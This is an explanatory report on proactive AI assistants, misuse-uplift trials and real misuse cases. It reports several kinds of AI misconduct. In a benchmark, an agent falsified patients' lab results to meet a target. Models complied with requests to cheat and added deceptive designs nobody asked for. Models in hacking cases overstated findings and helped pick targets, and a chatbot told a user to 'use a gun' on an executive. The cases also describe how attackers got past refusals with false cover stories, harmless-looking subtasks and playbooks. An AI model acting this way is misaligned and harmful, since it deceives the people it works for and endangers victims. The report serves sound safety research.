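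The participants also cared about being asked. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to get confirmation before adding any language practice to the calendar. The agent asks on one day but adds a session without asking on another, with no scheduling conflict or error. Across all scenarios, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale after the agent overstepped or otherwise departed from the user's preference, and rose by only 1.27 when it returned to doing what the user wanted. The participants were reading about somebody else's assistant, so they might react differently over weeks of using one themselves.

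The same paper tests nine models in simulations lasting a week or more. The best, Claude Opus 5, took the amount of initiative the user preferred only 52.4% of the time. It correctly prioritized urgent work and put off competing tasks in 51.7% of cases, while every other model scored below 20%.

### What the user doesn't know to ask

The strongest reason to let an assistant propose goals is that people can't ask about what they don't know. Suppose a charity's donations are falling because many donors' bank cards expired in the same month, and the donors think they are still giving. The manager wouldn't know to ask about this. An assistant with access to the payment records might notice the expired cards, but that would help only if it told the manager without being asked.

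Kaur and colleagues argue that Horvitz's kind of reasoning doesn't cover such cases. An assistant can estimate which of several known goals a user has, but it can't assign a probability to a goal it hasn't considered. It may be very confident that the manager wants to write to former donors and still miss that those donors never meant to stop giving.

Kaur and colleagues propose that the better an assistant understands the situation, the more strongly it can commit itself. When its understanding is weak, it should ask, suggest, or take steps that are easy to undo. They draw on research on initiative in organizations, which distinguishes an employee's fixed duties from a surrounding area where initiative is welcome because mistakes can be corrected. The charity's assistant could therefore mention the expired cards on fairly thin evidence, but it should not write to 400 donors about them. This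 approach is sensible, but it leaves the assistant to judge how well it understands the situation, and Kaur and colleagues say that how to represent this understanding is an open question.

A goal can also be new at one level and old at another. In the example of the expired cards, the manager had no goal concerning cards but certainly wanted donations to recover. The manager's reply, "yes, please fix that", is good evidence that the proposal serves the older goal, because the connection is easy to check. A proposal to start a podcast for supporters might get the same answer, but it would be much harder to say which existing goal it served. Anyone reviewing an accepted proposal should look for the most specific goal the user had expressed beforehand, and treat everything more specific as the assistant's contribution.

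### Assistants that speak first

Companies have recently begun selling assistants that do this. OpenAI announced always-on agents in ChatGPT, called dots, on September 29, 2026 (*Introducing dots*). *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a dot can monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete the next steps. Meta has a rival called Muse, and Anthropic opened a waitlist for Claude Duet in October. *Claude Duet is Anthropic’s proactive AI agent answer to Muse* (Schoon, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Duet is aimed at professionals and small business owners "with more on their plates than they can track". The charity manager would fit that description. Quartz (2026) describes an agent that works in groups, Claude Tag, which joins a company's Slack channels, flags updates and can act on its own.

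OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2, says that dots "find ways to help before you ask". Its examples vary in how much the user contributes. A user who asks a dot to look for apartments within a budget supplies the goal and much of the standard for success. In another example, a dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-matching policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user supplied only the purchase and the approval, but nearly everyone would want the $300, so the dot can safely assume the user already wanted to save money.

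In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026), an investor and blogger who has been testing Muse and dots, argues for such proposals. Siegler thinks many people don't know what to do with an assistant that can do almost anything, so they ask for nothing. Suggestions get them started. They also save effort, even if only five minutes at a time, on chores that people put off until it is too late. One can add that a good proposal may be better than anything the user would have found alone, as it was for the pilots flying from Oakland to Joliet.

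In the same essay, Siegler warns that assistants that speak up too often will annoy people, and that suggestions based on private information can be "creepy". Users tend to notice both problems and can switch the assistant off. Steering is harder to notice, as it was for the people who wrote essays with slanted suggestions. A proposal that arrives before the user has thought about the matter also removes the chance to find out what they would have wanted without it.

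The developer's interests can also differ from the user's. Siegler thinks suggestions are the key to keeping people using these services, which benefits users if the suggestions are useful but benefits the company either way. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that ChatGPT Plus users in the United States are getting Wallet, which lets them approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT. If an assistant can both suggest and make purchases, its developer may have a reason to have it suggest more.

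Under Horvitz's rule, a modest incentive could substantially lower the threshold for asking. Suppose a developer earned commission on purchases and therefore added 0.2 to the value it assigned to asking, whether or not the user already wanted to buy. Asking would then be worth 0.9 + 0.1p, and the assistant would start asking at a p of 0.11 instead of 0.33. It would still seek approval every time, and some users would be pleased with what they bought, so no single conversation would reveal the change.

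To compare proposals with silence, Tang and colleagues suggest randomly deciding whether an assistant speaks at each moment when it might, and then measuring what happens to the user, including over the long term. None of the 13 benchmarks and studies they compare in detail ran such a trial. Only two measured any outcomes for real people, and neither followed individuals over the long term. Nobody should randomly withhold a warning that a user is about to send money to a fraudster, but a developer could randomly withhold an offer to buy new headphones, and then see how many people bought them anyway and how many later wished they had.

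## How to measure misuse uplift when the model supplies ideas

Randomly withholding a model's proposal shows how it affects an ordinary decision, such as whether to buy headphones. Researchers use a similar method to measure how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm, but they usually withhold the whole model. Their results therefore combine the effects of the answers people asked for and the ideas the model proposed.

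### What an uplift trial measures

Misuse uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign similar people to work with or without a model, give everyone the same task and amount of time, and score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. The group without a model normally keeps its internet access, since a real offender would have it. The task is a proxy for a harmful one and requires some of the same skills.

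The word "uplift" can mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. Researchers also set different standards for it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study of people with no laboratory experience, reserves "real uplift" for cases where a model makes a beginner competent at a complex technical task. By that standard, a beginner who scores 17% on a test instead of 5% may have gained nothing, though a looser standard would count this as a large gain.

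### Two biology studies with different results

Two studies from February 2026 tested novices in biology, one at a computer and one at the laboratory bench.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, from multiple-choice questions to coding problems with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without models. Those with models could use several at once, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

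Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of being correct that the controls had, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The 3.97 for topics in the essay experiment is also an odds ratio. Estimated accuracy was about 5% for the controls and just over 17% for the novices with models, roughly three and a half times as high, so even the assisted novices were wrong far more often than right.

The assisted novices did better than the controls on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology task for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. The two groups scored about the same on it (0.58 for controls and 0.53 for assisted novices). One explanation is that models help novices largely by showing them where to start, and here everyone already had a starting point. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes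 refused to help.

The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49%, while people using models scored 25%. On a broader set of biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. Novices beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, although a few of them had found questions from it online. Zhang and colleagues conclude that users were not getting the models' best performance. Users who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

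The laboratory trial was larger and more tightly controlled. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using models, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each person was in.

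Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without. Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

There were signs that models helped people modestly, even when they didn't complete the work. When the task was to keep cells alive and growing, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, people with models were also more likely to reach the step. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

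Heavier use of the models did not predict success, but this finding is weak. The researchers could test it only on the cell task, and their estimate is compatible with heavy use helping quite a lot or hurting somewhat. They also did not randomize how much participants used the models, and participants who were struggling may have asked for more help.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That seems likely. Both groups in the laboratory study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of one.

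### When the novice has to lead

In both studies, novices usually had to decide what to ask, when to ask it and what to do with the answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which follow-up questions to ask or recognize when an answer is wrong. If so, the novices did not get all the help the models could have given. A model that took the lead, by asking about the user's situation, setting out the steps and saying what to do next, might therefore help novices more than the models in these trials did.

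This is an inference, because neither study varied who led, but some evidence from ordinary use supports it. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analyzed 27,000 conversations and found that novices tend to accept what a model gives them, while fluent users refine their goals and question the results. Novices also had more failures they didn't notice, in which the conversation seemed to end well but didn't give them what they needed. Similarly, according to the biosecurity review, people with basic university training in biology will probably benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions.

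A medical trial shows how much it might help for the model to lead, and where it might not. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked which conditions might be responsible. Three models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. They did worse than a control group who used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

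On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. Roughly 26 of the 60 points were lost in conversations where they didn't, often because users had left out symptoms. A model that asked about symptoms might recover many of those points. The other 34 or so were lost because users didn't include a relevant condition in their final answer even though the model had named it. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

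A model that leads could recommend one option instead of listing several, but this helps only if the option is right. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong answers in one of the harder tasks. If such a model had led a novice through every step, the novice might have made the same mistakes sooner and with more confidence, much as some pilots followed the computer's poor route between the storms.

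Researchers have tested models that take more initiative, but on harmless tasks and mostly without measuring whether people succeeded. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a health assistant that asks people for context before advising them. In a randomized study, people rated it as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) reports a small experiment on browsing for content. People whose assistant started the conversation took 89 seconds on average to first come across underrepresented material, compared with 247 seconds for people who had to start it themselves. The first group felt no less in control. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) reports a study of 66 people that compared help they asked for with help that arrived on a timer, keeping the total amount the same. How the help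 arrived affected people's experience independently of how well they did.

### The missing comparison

No published misuse trial appears to compare a model that only answers questions with one that also proposes ideas. Such a trial would need three groups. In an invented example, 10% of people succeed without a model, 22% with a model that only answers, and 35% with one that also proposes. The full uplift is 25 percentage points, 12 from answers and 13 from proposals. A trial without the second group would measure the 25 points but could not show that removing the proposals would cut the uplift by about half.

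Both versions should use the same model with the same safeguards, so that they differ only in who leads. The first could answer factual questions and explain any method the user names, but not suggest goals, options or next steps. The second could also make those suggestions. The first version is harder to specify when a user asks, "What should I do now?" If the model replies with a plan, the trial measures only the effect of unrequested proposals. If the model declines, the trial measures the effect of all proposals, but the refusal frustrates users in a way that no real product would. The researchers should choose one rule before they start and report it.

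In the two biology studies, people could ask the models for a plan at any time, so the published results already include some proposals. Coding the transcripts with the seven-part table would show how many. That would be much cheaper than a new trial, but it could not show what the same people would have done without the proposals.

A new trial would need about 190 people in each of three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 22% and 35%. That is 570 people in all, nearly four times as many as in the laboratory trial. With 100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point difference would run from about 1 to 25 points.

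Developers often test far fewer participants. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person trial that tested whether a pre-launch version of the company's new model helped novices more than an existing model, Kimi K3. Participants had to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a bioweapon. The difference was not statistically significant, and one outlier had a large effect. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. Comparing two models can show which one helps more, but not how much either helps compared with having no model. Measuring that requires a group without a model, or at least a fixed standard for what counts as a dangerous plan.

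### Ability and willingness

People in an uplift trial attempt the task because researchers ask, and often pay, them to, so the trial measures whether a model makes them more able to do the task, not whether it makes them more willing. That is enough if the model only answers questions, since someone who asks how to do harm is presumably already considering it. But a model that proposes ideas could also affect who attempts harm.

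The two effects multiply:

number who succeed = number who try × chance of success

Suppose 20 people in a large population would attempt some crime and two would succeed. If a model raises the chance of success from 10% to 35%, seven would succeed. If its suggestions also lead another 20 people to try, 14 would succeed. An uplift trial would detect the rise from two to seven but not the doubling after that.

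Experiments on cheating measure willingness almost in isolation, because nobody needs a computer's help to lie about a die roll. In *Corrupted by Algorithms*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the number. A report of 1 was worth 50 pence and a report of 6 was worth £3, although the researchers paid only one in ten participants. Before reporting, most participants read short advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty, written either by other people or by GPT-J, an early language model.

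Honest reports would average 3.5. People who received no advice averaged 3.98, so some were already lying. Those who read dishonest advice from the model averaged 4.59, more than doubling the exaggeration from 0.48 to 1.09. Honest advice had no effect (4.00). Dishonest advice from a person worked as well as the model's (4.58), and telling people that the advice came from an AI made no difference.

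Dishonest advice seems to have made lying feel more acceptable. People who knew where their advice came from rated the justifiability of lying at 41 out of 100 after dishonest advice and 28 after honest advice. They still accepted most of the responsibility for what they reported, much as the essay writers felt in control of what they wrote.

### Asking for a result without naming the means

In Leib and colleagues' experiment, people received advice that encouraged dishonesty and did any cheating themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examines the reverse, in which a person sets a goal and a machine does the cheating. In the first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned between one and six cents for each report. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a machine to do it.

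About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. When people had to tell the machine which number to report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When people chose example data to train the machine, about 50% did. When people set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results.

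The dial's users could ask for more money without describing a lie. Six of its seven settings counted as cheating, which probably exaggerates the drop to 15%, but the main findings held when the researchers measured how far the reports exceeded the rolls. The dial controlled a simple program, not a language model. When people wrote instructions in their own words, as they would to a chatbot, only about a quarter asked for cheating, far fewer than with the dial. The difference suggests that having to spell out what they want affects people's choices more than dealing with a machine does.

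Köbis and colleagues also gave the written requests for full cheating to people and to four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models complied in 79% to 98% of cases, while about half the people refused, even though refusing could cost them money. In a version about declaring income, where the tax went to the Red Cross, the models complied less often but still more often than people did. Adding an explicit ban on the specific kind of cheating to the end of the user's message reduced compliance the most. These models are old, and newer ones might refuse more.

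The dishonesty in these experiments was far milder than serious crime. Participants could gain at most £3 in Leib and colleagues' experiment and 60 cents in the American one. Lying took a few seconds, required no skill or equipment, and carried no risk of prison. The money came out of a research budget or, in the tax version, slightly reduced a donation. Cheating at dice does predict some real misconduct, such as dodging fares and deceptive selling, so the results probably have some bearing on padded expenses or misleading advertisements. They give no reason to think that a suggestion could make an ordinary person willing to hurt somebody. No ethical experiment could test that directly, so the evidence on serious crime has to come from real cases.

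### Harmful means for an innocent goal

Suppose the charity manager asks for an email that will bring in more money. The model writes that an anonymous supporter will double every gift made before midnight, but no such supporter exists. The manager assumes the claim is a placeholder or a standard phrase and says "go ahead", and the charity defrauds its donors. A filter that judges only the request would have nothing to block, as when a model suggests reading a former business partner's email.

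Many tests of misuse would not catch this either, because they start with a user who wants to break the law. For *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used real court cases to write 5,747 illicit instructions covering 269 types of offense. GPT-4o gave unlawful help with about 43% of them. This is useful evidence of how models respond to illicit requests, but it doesn't cover harmful replies to legitimate requests.

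In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked four models for ordinary parts of a shopping website, such as a search panel or a page for canceling a membership. When the requests didn't mention anyone's interests, 52.5% of the results contained at least one deceptive design. Adding business goals, such as maximizing sales, raised the share by 15.8 percentage points. One cancellation page offered only a button to pause the membership. Others warned customers that they might never get their current price again.

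The study counts a wide range of design features as deceptive. The most common was using color to steer people, such as a bright red button to create urgency, which many designers would consider normal. Search panels nearly always had no deceptive features, but every banner advertising current deals had at least one. The study shows that models often add manipulation nobody asked for, but much of it is mild.

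More serious examples come from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), which now includes models from 2026. In each of its 40 simulated workplace tasks, an agent has a target to meet and rules to obey. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a medical trial, but the database has only 30. One model changed the laboratory results of the 25 ineligible patients so they would qualify.

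Each task comes in two wordings, one that orders the agent to reach the target and a softer one that only says the target matters. With the softer wording, the share of runs in which models deliberately broke the rules ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 56.4% for Grok 4.20. Of the 473 pairs of runs across all 12 models, 50 had a violation only with the order and 30 only with the softer wording. Li and colleagues suggest that an order can trigger a model's training to refuse when the softer wording does not. With only one run of each wording per model, some of the 30 could be due to chance.

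The researchers designed these tasks as stress tests, deliberately leaving loopholes and making honest success difficult or impossible, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents misbehave at work. *CoffeeBench* (2026) had agents run competing coffee businesses with the aim of making money, and observed no misconduct. No agent even messaged its direct rival, which price-fixing would have required. An innocent goal may be fairly safe unless it comes with a target that nobody can meet honestly.

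Neither the website study nor the workplace study directly tested a request filter. But their requests were mostly the kind that businesses make every day, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block much legitimate work. Checking the model's output and actions looks more promising. When Li and colleagues had the models evaluate their own runs afterwards, most of the models that had broken the rules classified at least 82% of their violations as unethical.

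These rates of harmful replies don't measure uplift, because nobody did the same tasks without a model. Chen and colleagues compared their results with an earlier survey of real shopping sites, but that comparison shows only which kinds of deception people and models use, not which of them deceives more. A proper trial would give web designers an ordinary brief, let half of them use a model, and count the deceptive features in both sets of pages. It could also record which of those features each designer noticed before approving the page.

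## How to read a misuse case for who made the decisions

Much of the evidence on serious crime comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. These reports usually describe how much of the work the model did, which is different from what it decided. A reader can get a better idea of who made the decisions by asking who chose the aim, the targets and the method, and who decided when to stop.

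Enough is public about three hacking cases to answer most of these questions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for not publishing it. The criminal targeted at least 17 organizations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 companies and government agencies and got into a handful. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a hacker used Claude and ChatGPT against Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli security firm, discovered this from conversations that were publicly accessible online.

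| Case | Aim | Targets | Method | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | The criminal's (money) | Whatever the model's scans turned up, ranked by the criminal's priorities | The criminal's guide, with the model choosing how to get in, which data to take and how much to demand | Not reported |
| Espionage | The operators' (intelligence) | The operators' | Mostly the model's, within a system the operators built | The operators approved each new stage and decided what to keep |
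| Mexico | The hacker's (government identities) | The hacker's at first, then partly the models' suggestions | The hacker's playbook, plus plans from the models | Not reported |

In all three cases, a person supplied the aim. The other columns are harder to fill in.

### A ransom set by the model

The extortionist gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, which included a cover story about authorized security testing, preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide" and says the model still made both tactical and strategic decisions. Claude chose which data to take and used the victims' stolen financial records to set ransoms. These were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, though some were higher.

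Three months later, in the espionage report, Anthropic wrote that humans in the extortion case had remained "very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions can be true if "directing" means being able to change the model's decisions. The criminal could presumably have changed any ransom, much as the charity manager could have rejected the emails. But neither report says how often the criminal changed one, so we know where the sums came from but not how closely anyone checked them.

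The model also wrote "profit plans" for the criminal, with options such as blackmailing the organization, selling its data or extorting the people named in it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) says in a caption that the company's staff created one widely circulated plan as a simulation. That plan lists four ways to profit and recommends starting with the organization, so it closely resembles the charity's three options and recommendation. It is reasonable to cite the case as evidence that the model offered options to criminals, but not to cite the four options, their order or the recommendation as the model's own words.

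### Four to six decisions

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work in the espionage case. In a shorter account on its website, Anthropic says humans stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. The operators chose the targets, approved the move from looking around to breaking in, authorized the use of stolen passwords, and decided what data to take and keep.

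The 80–90% figure measures only the share of the work, and one decision to target a particular ministry matters more than thousands of automated requests. The four to six decisions could be the most important in the campaign, or they could just be approvals of what the model recommended.

In one of Anthropic's two examples, the model worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. In the other, the model spent two to six hours going through a database and sorting what it found by value, and a person took five to twenty minutes to approve what to remove. If the shortest human times are paired with the shortest model times, and the longest with the longest, people accounted for about 3–5% of the total time.

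Nobody can read much of a stolen database in twenty minutes, so the operator was choosing from the model's account of what was valuable and effectively couldn't choose anything the model had overlooked. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the operator had formal authority over what to take, but the model probably had much of the real authority.

The model made many choices, but the operators controlled what it knew about the purpose of those choices. They lied to it, claiming to work for legitimate security firms, and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless separately. They also had to check its results rather than simply approve them, because the model often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work.

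### Where else to look

Of the three cases, the Mexican one gives the clearest evidence about who chose the targets. According to Gambit, the hacker wanted as many government identities as possible and asked Claude, "What other systems should we look in?" Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, takes this as a sign that some of the breaches were opportunistic rather than planned. If Claude's answers determined which agencies the hacker tried next, Claude helped choose the targets as well as doing work for the hacker.

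Simpson also said that "it" produced thousands of reports telling the operator which internal targets to attack next. Claims Journal prints the quotation right after a passage about ChatGPT and doesn't identify "it". Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* replaces the pronoun with "ChatGPT" in brackets. OpenAI says its tools refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. So it isn't settled which company's model named the targets, and the answer would matter a great deal in a lawsuit.

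Other parts of the story are disputed too. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied having been breached. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to make them sound dramatic. SC Media's later article, *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*, reports Gambit's finding that Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands. That figure again measures execution. The hacker had overcome Claude's early refusals by giving it a detailed playbook, so some of those commands presumably followed a method the hacker supplied.

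### Who ends up on the list

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its section on hacking says humans "retained the decisions that matter most to them", such as choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing what the model found. The paper also calls autonomy and harm "separate axes", because a human directed every step in several of the most serious breaches.

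The general statement about targets is probably right, but the report includes a partial exception. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers ran automated scans. People chose the kind of target and set the initial scope, but the system then used each round of findings to add particular targets to the list for the next.

The same division of labor appears in the report's cases of surveillance and propaganda, with more troubling results:

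- An Iranian security unit used Claude to analyze 155,216 tweets, and the analysis named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.
- A Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic scored its radio staff's articles and had Claude recommend whom to keep and whom to fire.
- An Iran-linked user had Claude develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces from public information.
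- An operation aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to rate people in Syria on how approachable they would be as informants on Uyghur armed groups.

In each case, the user decided what sort of person or thing to look for, and the model then helped decide which ones. The operators may see the second decision as a detail they are happy to delegate, but it is the most important decision in the operation to someone whose account is one of the 39. A description of who chose the targets should therefore record separately who chose the category and who chose the individual targets.

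The users also shaped these recommendations. In the radio case, Claude pointed out that the scoring gave weight to politics. The user kept the criteria but gave them more neutral names. Claude also refused a request to name real people as militants. Naming them could have led security forces to act against them.

Sometimes the report doesn't make clear who made the decisions. In one Chinese case, ten private citizens were marked for "control", which could mean interrogation or close monitoring. According to one passage, a police academy student identified the ten. According to another, Claude first refused to produce a report, and the user then got it to produce guidance naming them. The names could have come from material the student supplied, in which case the model only formatted the list of victims, or the model could have helped write the list by picking them out.

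The report's closest example of a model supplying an aim comes from biology. A customer of an unauthorized reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. In about an hour, the model wrote the whole application, including the central hypothesis. A hypothesis largely determines what a project investigates, so the model gave more than clerical help. But the customer presumably chose the subject, the proposal was about weakening a virus, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists it describes meant harm. The case is worrying because such knowledge also has dangerous uses, but it doesn't show a model proposing a weapon.

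In a Kenyan case at the other extreme, a user had Claude turn political talking points into batches of 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic says the people behind the campaign had decided its core messages before they used Claude. The model added volume and a natural tone, so the old assumption that users bring the goals holds almost perfectly here.

### The moment to stop

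Published cases include the least detail about who decided when to stop. Where that detail is available, people had often made the decision in advance. A Russian espionage group set its agents to keep revising a tool until it passed a test. The Chinese-speaking hackers had 13 agents that collected material on a schedule, and some of the group's work continued while its members were away. Nobody had to decide to continue, so there was no natural point for anyone to reconsider.

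In many of these cases, Anthropic stopped the model by banning the accounts, but a ban doesn't always end the operation. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a national surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so the ban stopped further engineering help but not the surveillance.

### A score that works without intent

Individual cases can't show what is usual. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact.

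Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so the risk is zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues add the factors instead. In their hypothetical case, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working attack tool that can spread by itself. The user has no harmful intent, so multiplication would give a risk of zero, although the tool is just as dangerous as one made on purpose.

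Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the three factors run from 0 to 1 and count equally. If the user scores 0 for threat, 0.8 for the model's contribution and 0.7 for potential impact, then:

multiplied: 100 × 0 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0

added: 100 × (0 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 50

The average score among the 832 accounts was 46.8, so the accidental case would score slightly above average on these invented weights. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that a score produced by addition indicates how much attention a case deserves, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

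This reasoning suits models that propose things, because the user may have no intent or may form one only during the conversation. But the score doesn't record who had the idea. It measures how much the model contributed to the "requested" harm, and in the example nobody requested any. MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalog of hacking techniques that the study used, has a similar gap. Guru and colleagues point out that it has no entry for an AI deciding mid-attack what to do next.

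The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The paper acknowledges that better detection could explain some of this rise. It also finds that users were asking for more help inside networks they had already entered.

### Why published cases look so autonomous

The 832 accounts suggest that ordinary misuse is less dramatic than the famous cases. Most of the users seem to have had a goal and wanted a tool. In 69% of the accounts, the user had Claude help develop tools for an attack, mostly malicious software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%), with an average score of 56.4, used it to move between computers inside a network, and Guru and colleagues found that users were generally much less likely to rely on a model for live decisions when doing this.

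Even this sample isn't representative. Guru and colleagues started with accounts that Anthropic had investigated and banned, and kept only those they knew enough about to classify. The September report is more selective still. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases for it, and says they "aren't typical misuse".

This kind of selection can badly distort a reader's estimate of how often models make the decisions. Suppose the model chooses the targets in one of every 100 misuse cases, and a company publishes that case along with two of the other 99. The model will have chosen the targets in a third of the published cases, so a reader who treated them as typical would overestimate the rate by a factor of more than 30.

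The distortion can also go the other way, because threat investigators look for malicious users and so are unlikely to notice a model that suggests something harmful to an innocent one. A charity manager who unknowingly approved a false claim a model suggested about matched donations would not appear in a report about state hackers and criminal gangs. These reports are therefore poor evidence of how often models introduce harmful ideas.

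### When a chatbot suggests violence

Outside testers can look for harmful suggestions directly. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports a test of ten chatbots by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys interested in violence. Eight of the chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* says that Claude discouraged violence in 76%.

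In most of these failures, the model helped with a plan the supposed teenager was already pursuing. But in seven cases Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, encouraged violence. It suggested physically attacking a politician the user disliked, and told a user to "use a gun" on a health insurance company's chief executive. IBTimes UK reports that nobody had prompted it to suggest methods.

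If that is right, the tester supplied a person and a grievance, and the chatbot supplied the means. This doesn't mean the chatbot would suggest violence to anyone who complains about an insurer, because the researchers were playing would-be attackers and may have supplied much of the aim too. The test shows that chatbots wrote these things, which is bad in itself, but not that the suggestions would have changed what a real teenager did next.

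Real cases are rarer, and reports of them often mix different kinds of claim. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The evidence in court included messages in which he told a Replika chatbot his purpose and it replied approvingly. The aim and the target were Chail's, and the chatbot encouraged him. In 2023, a judge sentenced him to nine years.

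The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, often comes up in the same discussions, but it doesn't belong in a count of violent proposals. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reproduces the Center for Countering Digital Hate's summary, which says that OpenAI's staff flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT and that the company banned the account without alerting the police. A lawsuit covered by LexisNexis accuses OpenAI of failing to notify the police. That allegation concerns what a company should do when it sees warning signs, not whether ChatGPT proposed the attack.

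### Responsibility for a borrowed plan

A criminal who follows someone else's plan is still responsible for the crime, so the extortionist is responsible for demanding the ransoms even though the model worked out the amounts. The AI Incident Database classifies the case as intentional and caused by a human. That is a fair judgment of responsibility, but the classification would be the same if the criminal had chosen every amount personally. Anyone studying how models influence crime therefore needs a separate record of what the criminal and the model each contributed.

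Where an idea came from can affect the user's guilt if it affects what the user knew. Fraud generally requires dishonesty, so a charity manager who invents a donor is more likely to be guilty of it than one who approves the model's draft in the honest belief that the donor exists. The second manager might still have to answer to regulators or repay the money for being careless. The extortionist cannot use this excuse, because they knew what the ransom notes were for.

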